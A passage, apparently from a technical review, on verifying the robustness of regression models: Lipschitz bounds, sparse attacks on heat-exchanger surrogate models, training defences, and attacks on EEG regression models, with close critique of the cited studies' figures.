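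$$f(x)=\tfrac12-\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac12\right)-\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac12-x\right).$$

The network's graph is a tent that rises with slope 1 and falls with slope −1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of the spectral norms is 2 because it includes the case where both units are active at once, although one switches off exactly where the other switches on. Chaining ten copies of the network raises the product to 1,024, but the true Lipschitz constant for inputs between 0 and 1 is still 1.

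Gupta and colleagues used a tighter method called LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. It relies on the fact that if the input of each ReLU changes by $h$, its output changes by some amount $a$ between 0 and $h$, so $a(h-a)\ge 0$.

In the tent network, changing $x$ by $d$ changes the inputs of the two units by $d$ and $-d$. If their outputs change by $a_1$ and $a_2$, the prediction changes by $-(a_1+a_2)$. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

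$$d^2-(a_1+a_2)^2=2a_1(d-a_1)+2a_2(-d-a_2)+(d-a_1+a_2)^2.$$

The first two terms on the right are nonnegative by the fact about ReLU units, and the third is nonnegative because it is a square. The left side is therefore nonnegative, so the prediction changes by no more than $x$ does. This proves an upper bound of 1 on the Lipschitz constant, which is its true value.

The limit we can prove depends on the multipliers in front of the first two terms, which are both 2 here. Multipliers of 4 would also give a valid proof, but of the weaker limit 1.41. LipSDP searches for the multipliers that give the lowest limit. This search is a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to its global optimum. To obtain a partial constant, the engineer multiplies the first-layer weights of every variable outside the group by ε and runs the same programme.

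The version that Gupta and colleagues used has one multiplier per hidden unit, or 300 for the flight network. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version with extra multipliers for pairs of units, which would bring the total to about 45,000, and reported that its results were very close to a lower bound on the true constant. In 2022, Pauli and colleagues published a counterexample to the lemma behind the paired version, so its results are not guaranteed to be upper bounds. The version with one multiplier per unit remains valid, but the closeness reported for the paired version is not evidence of how tight its bounds are.

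LipSDP measures perturbations in l2. For an l-infinity budget, an engineer has to multiply the bound by the square root of the number of free variables, which is about 3.2 for the ten continuous flight variables. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) derives bounds directly for l1 and l-infinity, which avoids this extra factor.

### The Lipschitz star

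Gupta and colleagues plot the results on a radar chart they call a Lipschitz star. Each branch represents one input variable, and the distance along it is that variable's partial constant. Each value of ε gives one curve. At ε = 1 all branches have the same length, and as ε falls the curve shrinks most along the branches of the variables that matter least. The curves never cross, because penalizing changes in the other variables more heavily cannot raise a partial constant.

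For the flight network, flight distance and the initial time estimate dominate. The constant for the initial estimate alone is close to the whole model's constant of 45.46. The longitudes of the two airports also have long branches. This fits the 2021 results, in which changing one variable per flight had 81% of the effect of the l2 attack.

Gupta and colleagues explain that separation rules stop an airliner from flying faster to make up for a longer route, and that the longitudes may reflect differences in equipment between countries. The initial estimate has a simpler explanation, since it is an earlier prediction of the same quantity. If it rises by an hour, the refined estimate should usually rise too, so a long branch is not in itself a fault.

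The branches also show upper bounds rather than measured sensitivities, so a variable with a smaller true constant can have a longer branch because its bound is looser.

To study pairs of variables, Gupta and colleagues defined a coefficient that is zero if a pair is no more sensitive than its stronger member, and one if the joint constant is √2 times as large:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2-1}\left(\frac{L_{jk}}{\max(L_j,L_k)}-1\right).$$

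Exhaust vacuum is the most sensitive variable in the power plant model. Its coefficients with the other three variables are between 0.04 and 0.06, while two of those three have a coefficient of 0.57 with each other. A high coefficient may only mean that two variables have similar strength, although Gupta and colleagues interpret it as a gain in sensitivity from coupling. For example, a linear model with slopes of 3 and 4 and no interaction between the variables has a joint constant of 5 and a coefficient of 0.60. With slopes of 4 and 12, the coefficient is 0.13.

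### A test with a known answer

To check the method, Gupta and colleagues trained networks on data from a formula whose partial constants they could calculate:

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1+100x_3-x_2^2+\gamma x_1x_3.$$

Each variable ranged from −50 to 50 across 5,000 generated cases, a fifth of which were kept for testing. Each network had two hidden layers of 30 units. With γ = 0, the slopes are 1, −2x₂ and 100, so the true constants for the single variables are 1, 100 and 100.

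They trained one network in the standard way and another with spectral normalisation, which limits the stretching factor of every layer. Each of the network's $m$ layers may have a spectral norm of at most $L^{1/m}$, which keeps the stretching factor of the whole network within a target $L$. The results for γ = 0 were as follows.

| Variables free to move | True constant | Bound, standard network | Bound, normalised network |
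|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 133.9 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 100 | 211.7 | 76.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 299.7 | 136.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 100.0 | 229.0 | 102.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 100.0 | 303.1 | 136.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 141.4 | 314.2 | 141.2 |
| All three | 141.4 | 315.3 | 141.2 |

The published table gives 122.5 as the true constant for variables 2 and 3, but the formula gives $\sqrt{100^2+100^2}=141.4$. Gupta and colleagues trained on rescaled data and do not explain how they converted the networks' slopes back to the original units, which the comparison requires.

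The standard network is accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.007, yet its bound for variable 1 is 134 times the true constant. Both can be correct because an error measure compares the heights of two curves, and a small ripple can have steep sides. The formula's outputs reach 7,550 in size, and 0.5% of that is about 38. If the network's output always stayed within 38 of the true value, its slope in variable 1 could still reach 134, but only over stretches of about half a unit in a range of 100.

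The gap may also arise because the bounds are loose. The true constants apply only within the cube from −50 to 50, while the networks' bounds apply everywhere, including regions without training data. LipSDP also allows for combinations of active units that no input can produce.

The table shows some of this looseness. Moving variable 1 and then variable 2, and applying the single-variable bounds, shows that the joint constant of the normalised network is at most $\sqrt{6.75^2+76.3^2}=76.6$. The published bound for the pair is 102.2, a third higher. The published bounds are also looser than those implied by the single-variable bounds for γ = 0.1 (108.1 compared with 90.6) and γ = 1 (119.4 compared with 99.9).

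Gupta and colleagues conclude that standard training greatly increased the network's sensitivity and made it vulnerable. Upper bounds can't establish this, because a network with a bound of 133.9 might have a true constant of 1. They do show that the normalised network's response to variable 1 is never steeper than 6.75. To narrow the range for the standard network's true constant, an engineer could compute that network's gradient at the 1,000 test cases and take the steepest slope as a lower bound.

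Gupta and colleagues adjusted the target until the normalised network's value for all three variables together (141.2) was similar to the formula's (141.4), so this match is not independent evidence either. The results for single variables are more informative, since they did not tune those separately. In all three experiments, the bounds put the variables in an order compatible with the true one. The standard network's bounds greatly understated the contrast, though, differing by a factor of 2.2 between variables 1 and 3 when the true constants differ by a factor of 100.

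The normalised network also has the opposite fault. It responds too weakly to variable 2 when x₂ is beyond 38.15 in either direction, because the formula's slope there exceeds the network's upper bound of 76.3. As x₂ rises from 38.15 to 50, the network must underestimate the change in output by at least 140. A test that measures only stability would miss this fault, because the network's predictions change less than the correct answers do.

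### Bracketing the worst case

An attack and a Lipschitz constant together enclose the true maximum fooling error:

$$\text{largest deviation found}\ \le\ \text{true maximum}\ \le\ L\,\delta.$$

On the power plant data, for example, the 2021 attack produced an average fooling error of 0.0040 with a budget of 0.1, so at least one case must have a deviation at least that large. In 2022, a network of the same design had a Lipschitz constant of 0.66, which limits the deviation to 0.066 for every case. The two networks came from separate training runs, but their ordinary errors were similar (0.0064 and 0.007). If they are treated as one model, the worst deviation lies between 0.0040 and 0.066.

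The model fails at a tolerance of 0.003, because the attack exceeded it, and passes at 0.1. At 0.03, neither the attack nor the upper bound shows whether the model passes, so the engineer has to look for a stronger attack or a tighter bound. Spectral normalisation lowered the constant to 0.25 and the bound to 0.025, so the normalised network passes at 0.03 for every case. If the tolerance applies to the deviation from the true value, the engineer has to add the model's original error to the bound.

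The width of the bracket measures the engineer's uncertainty about how fragile the model is, not the fragility itself. Part of the width in this example comes from comparing an average over cases with the steepest point anywhere. Using the largest single deviation from the attack instead of the average would narrow the bracket without extra computation.

For the flight model, the bracket may be much wider. Gupta and colleagues do not give a unit for the constant of 45.46. It can't be seconds per standard deviation, because a network whose predictions changed so little with its inputs could not distinguish a one-hour flight from a ten-hour one. If the unit is the same as for the errors in the 2021 study, a budget of 0.1 allows a deviation of 4.5, nearly 400 times the attack's average of 0.0118.

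The 2022 study also allows an estimate of that unit, since it reports the flight network's mean error as 496 seconds. If the earlier network was about as accurate, its mean error of 0.0092 also represents about 496 seconds, and one unit is about 15 hours. By this estimate, the attack moved the average prediction by more than ten minutes, while the Lipschitz bound would allow almost three days. An engineer could reject the model for a five-minute tolerance based on the attack, but the bound is too loose to justify approving it for any realistic tolerance.

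### Exact answers and local bounds

Within each linear region of a ReLU network, every unit stays either on or off. An engineer can therefore list all on/off patterns, calculate the gradient for each and take the longest. Pintore and Després note that the computing time for this calculation grows exponentially with the number of units. The power plant network has 16 hidden units and 65,536 patterns, which a computer can check quickly. The networks in the synthetic test have 60 units and about 10¹⁸ patterns, and the flight network has 300 units and about 10⁹⁰. The longest gradient in the full list is only an upper bound unless the engineer removes the patterns that no input can produce.

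Local methods reduce the number of patterns by considering only perturbations within the budget around one case. Suppose the input to a unit is 3, and no allowed perturbation can take it below 2.6. The unit then stays on, so the calculation can treat it as linear. If similar checks show that 290 of the flight network's 300 units each stay on or stay off, only 1,024 patterns remain. Integer programming can search such patterns without trying each one. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) lists it among the estimation methods for ReLU networks. When the search finishes, it gives the exact worst-case perturbation for that case, so the upper and lower bounds meet.

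This precision applies to one case at a time. To cover the test set, the engineer would have to repeat the calculation for 739,891 flights, and the results would not extend to new ones. A global constant covers every flight, but it has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere, including at combinations of inputs that no flight could have. Local methods that only sample gradients near a case are faster, but Fazlyab and colleagues point out that they do not guarantee an upper bound.

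*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) makes global bounds faster to compute by using formulas to choose valid LipSDP multipliers instead of solving the semidefinite programme. Any valid choice gives a guaranteed bound, like the multipliers of 4 in the tent example, but the bounds from this method are somewhat looser.

### A Lipschitz target as a requirement

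An engineer can also set the limit before training by dividing the tolerance by the budget, which gives the largest acceptable Lipschitz constant. With a tolerance of five minutes and measurement errors of up to 0.1 standard deviations, the limit is 50 minutes per standard deviation. Gupta and colleagues report that many industries currently set such limits from a safety analysis of acceptable perturbations.

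Even the best model may not meet the target. Suppose the initial time estimate has a standard deviation of 90 minutes (an invented figure) and the best model's prediction changes by one minute for each minute of change in that estimate. The model's slope is then 90 minutes per standard deviation, and no training method can reduce it to 50 without making the model worse. The engineer would have to obtain a more accurate initial estimate or accept a wider tolerance. Partial constants help because they allow a separate target for each measurement.

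Gupta and colleagues compared spectral normalisation with adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attacked the network and added the perturbed cases to its training data. On the flight data, they attacked only the five most sensitive variables, after finding that attacking all the variables worked no better.

| Dataset | Lipschitz bound: standard | Normalised | Adversarial | Mean error: standard | Normalised | Adversarial |
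|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.0066 | 0.0068 |
| Car fuel economy | 2.75 | 0.76 | 1.84 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.042 |
| House prices | 18.56 | 8.06 | 16.50 | 2.45 | 2.96 | 2.35 |
| Flights | 45.46 | 16.62 | 34.26 | 496 s | 479 s | 495 s |

Spectral normalisation lowered every bound by more than half, and adversarial training lowered them less. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the gain in stability did not significantly affect accuracy. This is true for three of the datasets, where the error fell slightly, but for house prices it rose by 21%, and in the synthetic test with γ = 1 the squared error more than doubled, from 0.006 to 0.014. Gupta and colleagues give one result per setting and don't report the variation between training runs, so the small improvements could be due to chance.

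How much accuracy the model loses depends partly on how the engineer enforces the limit. Shi and colleagues point out that holding every layer's spectral norm to one prevents a ReLU network from representing even some simple functions, such as the absolute value. They instead add a training penalty based on a refined product that accounts for units that cannot be active together. For the tent network, this product is exactly 1, however many copies are chained.

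They prove that a network trained in this way can learn at nearly the best possible rate as the data grow, while its expected Lipschitz constant stays below a fixed limit. The theorem requires a very smooth target function, with roughly eight orders of derivatives when there are 14 input variables. This is a strong assumption for flight times. The fixed limit can also be enormous. With only two variables, the proof allows one component of the network a limit of $e$ raised to a power above 10¹¹. Their numerical experiments are therefore better evidence for using the penalty in practice, since it reduced sensitivity and left accuracy comparable. *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* (Delattre, 2025) also treats a Lipschitz limit as a principle for designing networks.

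Safety-critical aviation systems need certification before they enter operation. In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to verify that a trained model is stable under small input changes and, separately, that it is robust in adverse conditions. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods, such as mathematical proofs, to assess the robustness of neural networks. The developer still has to derive the Lipschitz target, because the tolerance and the likely measurement errors depend on the system.

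## A heat exchanger model: letting the search choose the variables

Gupta and colleagues chose in advance which variables of the flight model to attack. An engineer with a hundred variables may not know which group to try, but can instead set only k, the maximum number of variables that may change, and let the search pick both the variables and their new values.

In March 2026, a research group based mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published such a test of four models of a heat exchanger, a device that moves heat into or out of a flowing fluid. The models are surrogates, which are fast learned substitutes for a slow physical simulation. One simulation takes 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor, while a surrogate takes about two milliseconds. Plant operators could use a surrogate to estimate conditions where no sensor would survive. In April, three members of the group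 tested a defence in *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026).

### 102 variables from three numbers

The models take 102 input variables. Two are the velocity and temperature of the fluid at the inlet, and the other 100 give the heat flux, the heat entering each square metre of wall, at points along the exchanger. The models predict the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 locations, a total of 15,908 numbers. The group trained the models on 1,236 simulations and kept 310 as test cases. The clean error, the error on unperturbed cases relative to the size of the true values, was between 1.28% and 1.52%.

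All four models encode the operating conditions and the location separately, then combine the encodings in different ways. NOMAD multiplies them and passes the result through another network. S-DeepONet processes the heat flux one point at a time with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier points. POD-DeepONet builds each predicted quantity from 32 fixed patterns found in the training simulations. MIMONet places the encodings side by side and feeds them to a final network. The original MIMONet, introduced in *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), multiplies them instead, so the results below may not apply to it.

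The 102 variables hold much less information than 102 independent ones would, because Kobayashi and colleagues, whose work is the source of the data, varied only the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the strength of the heat flux. *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (Howes, Ahmed and Alam, 2026) uses the same benchmark and gives the flux profile as $A\sin(\pi x/H)$, where $H$ is the length of the exchanger. This is half a sine wave, with zero flux at both ends and a peak in the middle, so its height $A$ fixes all 100 flux values.

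A search that changes single flux values therefore creates profiles unlike any in the training data. The Illinois group considers them physically plausible because each value stays within its usual range. It also says they lie inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training cases. But the changed flux profiles lie outside it, because any weighted average of these half sine waves is another half sine wave.

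### How the search works

The group used differential evolution, which improves a population of guesses by combining them. It needs only the model's predictions, not gradients, so an engineer can test even a model whose supplier keeps its structure secret. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) applied the method to image classifiers in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. They could change the assigned category of 68% of the pictures in one standard test set by altering a single pixel.

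With k = 1, each guess is a position in the list of 102 variables and a new value for the variable at that position. The search starts with 40 guesses. In each round, it takes the best guess so far and adds between half and all of the difference between two other guesses. It rounds the position to a whole number, runs the model on the changed case, and keeps the new guess if it moves the prediction further than the guess it would replace. After at most 150 rounds, or about 6,000 runs of the model, a final step fine-tunes the values. With k = 3, each guess has six numbers and the limit rises to 18,000 runs.

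If only one variable is changed, an engineer could try 50 values of each of the 102 variables in 5,100 runs and would be unlikely to miss the worst case. With three variables, there are 171,700 possible groups, each with many combinations of values to try, so a guided search becomes worthwhile.

Each new value must lie within one standard deviation of the training average, so how far a variable can move depends on where it starts. Inlet velocity averages 4.51 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the search can set it anywhere from 4.25 to 4.77. A case that starts at 4.5 can move by at most 0.27 m/s, but one that starts at 5.0 can move by 0.75, almost three standard deviations. The effect on the flux is larger still because the group lists one average (12,588 W/m²) and one standard deviation (6,303 W/m²) for the whole profile. At the ends of the exchanger, where every simulation has a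 flux of about zero, the search can only insert values between 6,285 and 18,891 W/m².

### How many cases failed

The group measures the fooling error as a percentage of the size of the original prediction and counts an attack as successful when this error exceeds 30%. The table gives the share of test cases in which the search succeeded.

| Model | Clean error | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
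| MIMONet | 1.34% | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% |
| NOMAD | 1.28% | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% |
| S-DeepONet | 1.45% | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.52% | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |

Four models with almost the same clean error thus respond very differently to changes in three variables. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. The same model had the lowest clean error on all five families of equations tested, but the rankings changed substantially when test conditions differed from training conditions. In *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that small structured perturbations could destabilise accurate models in five sciences, including fluid dynamics and climate modelling, and that the failure patterns varied by science.

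The 30% threshold makes S-DeepONet's jump from 17.1% to 94.5% look more abrupt than the change in its predictions. When the search changed only flux values, the average deviation among successful attacks rose from 16% with one variable to 43% with three. (These averages also include attacks that passed only a lower threshold.) MIMONet's average stayed between 24% and 28% for every k, so many of its cases probably fall just below 30%. A 20% threshold would give a very different table, with POD-DeepONet's rates, for example, rising above 70%.

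The 30% is hard to convert into an engineering tolerance. The average pressure deviations under attack are between 51% and 73%, but pressure in the training data only ranges from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, a span of about 4%, so these can hardly be percentages of the actual pressure. The group probably calculated them after rescaling each output to run from −1 to 1, in which case a 70% deviation is at most about 1,400 pascals.

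This also affects the headline comparison, a reported rise in error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63% in the worst cases, or a factor of 25 to 42. According to a note, the clean errors use the original units. The models' mean squared error on held-out data is 0.012 to 0.014, apparently for the rescaled outputs. Its square root is about 0.11, so on that scale the clean error would be at least 11% and the factor at most about three to six.

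### Random changes and missing cases

For comparison, the group set randomly chosen variables to random values, with 50 tries per case. With three variables changed, this moved S-DeepONet past 30% in 1.0% of cases, compared with 94.5% for the search. Kobayashi and colleagues had already found their own model resilient to random noise on this heat exchanger, but that is only weak evidence of how it behaves in the worst case.

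The comparison is uneven because the search gets up to 18,000 runs and the random method gets 50. A random group of three variables also has a 1 in 171,700 chance of being the three to which the model is most sensitive. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the choice of variables matters. To find out how much the values matter, an engineer could keep the variables that the search chose and draw their values at random.

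MIMONet's 13.1% rate is uncertain. The group reports attacking all 310 cases, but the 95% confidence interval, 8.6% to 19.3%, is as wide as one would expect from about 150 cases. Another table lists the same rate as 20.4%. S-DeepONet's rate is 94.5% in both places, far higher than either figure for MIMONet.

The group reports rates, averages, distributions and a few individual examples, but not which cases failed. Calculating from the percentages, changing one variable was enough to make S-DeepONet fail in 53 of its 310 cases, and changing three was enough in 293. Readers can't tell what the 17 cases that withstood the attack had in common. Because three numbers describe every original case, a plot of the failures against inlet velocity, inlet temperature and flux strength would show whether they cluster. The engineer would have to allow for the uneven limits, since a case with an unusual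 inlet velocity may fail only because the search could move it further.

### The effective perturbation dimension

To explain the differences between models, the group calculated how evenly each one spreads its sensitivity over the variables. The l2 length of the Jacobian's column for variable $i$, written $s_i$, is that variable's sensitivity. The effective perturbation dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

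It is 1 if only one variable has an effect and 102 if all 102 variables have equal effects. For the slopes 3, 4 and 12 in the earlier worked example, it is 19²/169 = 2.14, so the sensitivity is about as concentrated as in a model with two equally important variables.

A low value means that changing one variable can do much of the damage. If $s_{\max}$ is the largest sensitivity, then

$$\sum_i s_i^2\ \le\ s_{\max}\sum_i s_i,$$

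and dividing both sides by $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sum_i s_i$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}}\ \le\ \frac{s_{\max}}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}.$$

In the example, the bound is 0.68 and the actual ratio is 12/13 = 0.92.

The group interprets this ratio as the share of the damage from an attack on all variables that an attack on one can achieve. It extends the idea to k variables by splitting the largest possible deviation into a magnitude, proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$, and a concentration factor:

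$$\rho(k)=\sqrt{\frac{\text{sum of the } k \text{ largest } s_i^2}{\text{sum of all } s_i^2}}.$$

This split is exact only for a linear approximation of the model, and only if the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal, meaning that the effects of different variables on the output do not overlap. The main text calls the split exact, and the appendix uses the orthogonality condition in the proof but leaves it out of the theorem. Without that condition, effects can reinforce or cancel each other, most clearly in a model with one output, where every effect changes the same number. In the worked example, moving all three variables by 0.1 changes the prediction by 1.9, and moving the third alone changes it by 1.2, so the third variable's share is 63%, below the supposed minimum of 68%.

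The group measured the overlap between columns by the cosine of the angle between them, where 0 means no overlap, and found an average below 0.05. Overlap this small hardly matters for three variables, but its effect grows with the number of variables. If every pair of 102 equally sensitive variables had a cosine of 0.05, moving them all together could have about 2.5 times the effect that the formula gives.

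An average can also hide a few strong overlaps. For S-DeepONet, three separate effects of 16% would combine to 28% if they were orthogonal and to 49% if they added up. The observed average is 43%, which is closer to the sum. The averages come from different cases, so this is only weak evidence that the last few flux values push the prediction in the same direction.

### Why concentration does not predict fragility

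Concentration alone does not make a model fragile. POD-DeepONet is the most concentrated of the four models, with an effective dimension of 1.02, almost the minimum. S-DeepONet has 4.35 and the other two about 32. Yet with three variables free, the search succeeded on only 25.2% of POD-DeepONet's cases, compared with 94.5% of S-DeepONet's.

One reason is that the measure does not depend on steepness, so multiplying every slope by ten leaves it unchanged. The group therefore also looks at the average sensitivity per variable, which is 0.0003 for POD-DeepONet, 0.0008 for S-DeepONet and about 0.002 for the others. It concludes that this low sensitivity protects POD-DeepONet.

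That average understates the sensitivity of a concentrated model, because it averages the slope of one variable over all 102. The total length $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$ allows a better comparison and can be calculated from the published figures. By the definition above, it equals 102 times the average sensitivity divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$.

| Model | Effective dimension | Total length (approximate) | Guaranteed minimum for the most sensitive variable | Success with k = 1 |
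|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 24.5% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.039 | 0.019 | 17.1% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.042 | 0.007 | 9.4% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.040 | 0.007 | 8.6% |

The total lengths are similar, and POD-DeepONet is the most fragile model when one variable is free. With three free, it no longer is, because it has no second sensitive variable for the attack to exploit. Its sensitivity to each flux value is about 10⁻¹², effectively zero, so raising k from 1 to 10 adds only five percentage points. The effective dimension measures how much of the available damage an attack can do with one variable, but not how large that damage is or how quickly it grows with more variables.

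The group also credits the 32 fixed patterns with capping POD-DeepONet's error. But the patterns restrict only the shape of a prediction, not its size, which depends on how much of each pattern the network adds. The group's own upper bound depends on the slopes of that network, not on the number of patterns.

### Attacks that the search missed

By the nesting rule, allowing more variables to change cannot lower the true success rate. The rule applies here because the search can select the same variable three times and so change only one. Yet at a 20% threshold, POD-DeepONet's measured success rate falls from 73.6% (228 of 310 cases) to 71.9% (223 cases) when the search can change more variables. The wider search therefore missed a successful attack in at least five cases. As with the wine model, reusing the narrower search's result would have prevented this.

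The gaps were larger in a second comparison, in which the group also tried projected gradient descent, which searches step by step along the slopes, like the optional refinement in the flight study. With ten variables free, it succeeded on 82% of NOMAD's cases in the comparison, while differential evolution succeeded on 66%. The 62.3% in the main results is therefore probably well below the true rate.

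The order was reversed on POD-DeepONet, where differential evolution succeeded on 34% of the cases and the gradient method on no more than 6%. The gradient method's average deviation fell from 3.3% with one variable to 1.8% with three, although the true maximum cannot fall when more variables are allowed to change. Neither method is reliable for every model, so it is safer to run both and keep the larger deviation for each case.

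### Would a correct model respond too?

Deviations in all of these results are measured from the model's own prediction on the unperturbed input. The methods do not describe simulating a changed case, so a large deviation does not show that the new prediction is wrong.

This matters most for attacks on the inlet conditions. With one variable free, every successful attack on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed the inlet velocity or temperature. In the group's three-variable examples for MIMONet and NOMAD, the velocity rises from about 4.5 to 4.8 m/s. A correct model's output would change too, with the fluid moving about 7% faster and pressure differences growing by roughly 7% to 14%.

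A case with only its inlet velocity or temperature changed is also much like those in the training data, so the model should be about as accurate there as anywhere else, unless the search has found an unusual weak spot. The single-variable results for these three models may therefore mostly reflect how strongly the flow depends on the inlet conditions. If a sensor misreports the velocity, the prediction will be wrong for the real heat exchanger, but a perfect model's prediction would be wrong too, so the remedy would be a better sensor. The group could check whether this explains MIMONet's results by simulating the 29 changed cases, which would take 22 to 44 hours if run one after another.

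S-DeepONet's response to the heat flux looks like a real fault. About half of its successful three-variable attacks changed only flux values, mostly the last few along the exchanger. In an average case, raising the last three as far as the search allows adds about 6% to the total heat. POD-DeepONet provides stronger evidence, because its predictions hardly depend on the flux, yet its clean error is only slightly higher than that of the other models. The flux must therefore have little influence on pressure and velocity in these simulations, so a model whose prediction changes by 43% when three flux values change is almost certainly wrong.

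The group attributes the fault to S-DeepONet's recurrent network, whose memory after the last point determines the prediction. *Sequential Deep Operator Networks (S-DeepONet) for Predicting Full-field Solutions Under Time-dependent Loads* (2023) introduced the design for loads that vary over time, where the most recent values often matter most, but the last point on a wall has no such special role. The pattern of attacks supports this explanation. The flux is zero at both ends of the exchanger, so the search can make equally large changes at either end. For S-DeepONet, it concentrated on the end that the network reads last, while for MIMONet and NOMAD, which do not read the profile in order, it changed values near both ends.

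The appendix partly answers the question about correct responses. It proves that as a model's outputs and slopes both approach those of the true physics, so does its response to a fixed perturbation. The group presents this as an impossibility result showing that accurate models are inherently vulnerable. It also means that a perfect model could fail the group's test. The group lists the single heat exchanger and the limit of one standard deviation as limitations, but not the choice of reference output.

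### Training on the correct answer

In their April follow-up, Roy and colleagues measure the error under attack by comparing the model's prediction for the changed input with the correct answer for that input, which they compute with a numerical solver. They use a much simpler problem, Burgers' equation, which describes a fluid moving in one dimension. The model receives the fluid's initial velocity at 64 points and predicts the velocities one unit of time later.

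The attack adds a smooth bump to the initial velocities at about 30% of the points, so it is no longer sparse. The search chooses only the bump's centre and height. An engineer could therefore find almost the exact worst case by testing every combination of 64 centres and 61 heights, which takes 3,904 runs of the model.

Roy and colleagues compared five ways of training a model, each with a total of 600 simulations.

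| Training | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth starting velocities only | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Random bumps added to 60% of the data | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Smooth data with a denoising layer | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Data aimed at weak spots | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Data aimed at weak spots, with a denoising layer | 1.21% | 0.83% |

To collect more data where the model is weak, they first train it on 50 smooth simulations and attack it. They then run 20 new simulations, some near the bumps that increased the error most, and retrain. They repeat this until they have used up the 600 simulations. If the clean error rises by more than a tenth, they increase the share of smooth cases in the next round. The denoising layer compresses the 64 values to 32 numbers, expands them again and mixes the result with the original values in a learned proportion.

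Adversarial training usually teaches a model to keep its original prediction when the data change. Roy and colleagues instead train the model on the solver's answer for the changed case. This guards against the model responding too weakly, as the normalised network did in the synthetic test by Gupta and colleagues. *StablePDENet* (2026) similarly aims to bring a model's response closer to the true solver's, rather than make the model as insensitive as possible.

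Adding random bumps to the training data cut the error under attack from 12.15% to 4.53%, so much of the original failure came from the lack of such cases in training. The heat exchanger models may be vulnerable to the altered flux profiles for the same reason.

Roy and colleagues call their results preliminary. They trained each model once, so the difference between 1.74% and 0.83% could be partly due to chance, though the fall from 12.15% is probably too large for chance to explain. They used differential evolution both to find the weak spots and to test the finished models, which may favour the two methods that trained on those weak spots. They have not yet tried the defence on the heat exchanger.

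The follow-up also misdescribes parts of the March study. It cites clean errors below 10⁻⁵, but those in the March tables are 1.3% to 1.5%. It also cites success rates above 98% for all four models, which do not match the rates at the 30% threshold.

The two studies also define the effective perturbation dimension differently. The March study calculates it from the lengths of the Jacobian's columns, while the follow-up refers to how quickly the Jacobian's singular values decay. Singular values measure how strongly the model responds along independent directions, each of which can mix many variables. A model with one output has only one nonzero singular value, so a measure based on singular values would show its sensitivity as fully concentrated even if all 102 variables mattered equally, whereas the column-based measure would give 102. The column-based measure is the relevant one for a search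 that may change only a few variables.

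## Drowsiness estimates and house prices: ranking individual cases by fragility

The heat exchanger group counted how many cases failed at one fixed budget. That count doesn't distinguish cases that fail after a tiny change from cases that fail only at the full budget. To rank cases, an engineer can instead fix the output change and search for the smallest perturbation that causes it. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) did this for models that estimate drowsiness or reaction time from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

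### The smallest change that moves a prediction

For a case $x$ with true value $y$, they state the problem as

$$\min_e\ \|e\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad T(x+e)-y\ \ge\ t,$$

where $t$ is the required rise in the output. The formula measures the rise from the true value, but their algorithms and their test of success measure it from the original prediction. This affects a ranking. With the true value as the reference, cases that the model already overestimates need less of a push, so the ranking mixes instability with ordinary error.

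Their first algorithm, CW-R, adapts an attack on classifiers by Carlini and Wagner. It minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2+c\cdot\max\{T(x)+t-T(x'),\,0\},$$

where $x'$ is the changed case. The second term is a penalty that disappears once the prediction has risen by $t$.

1. Start from a random point with a small weight $c$.
2. Take many small steps that lower the sum, and store the successful point closest to the original case.
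3. Lower $c$ if the last point reached the target, so that distance counts for more, and raise it if not.
4. Repeat for nine rounds and return the closest successful point.

The second algorithm, IFGSM-R, is faster and cruder. It starts at the case itself and takes about 25 steps, each of which moves every number by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the prediction. A cap limits the total change to any one number, and the group tried caps from 0.001 to 0.03.

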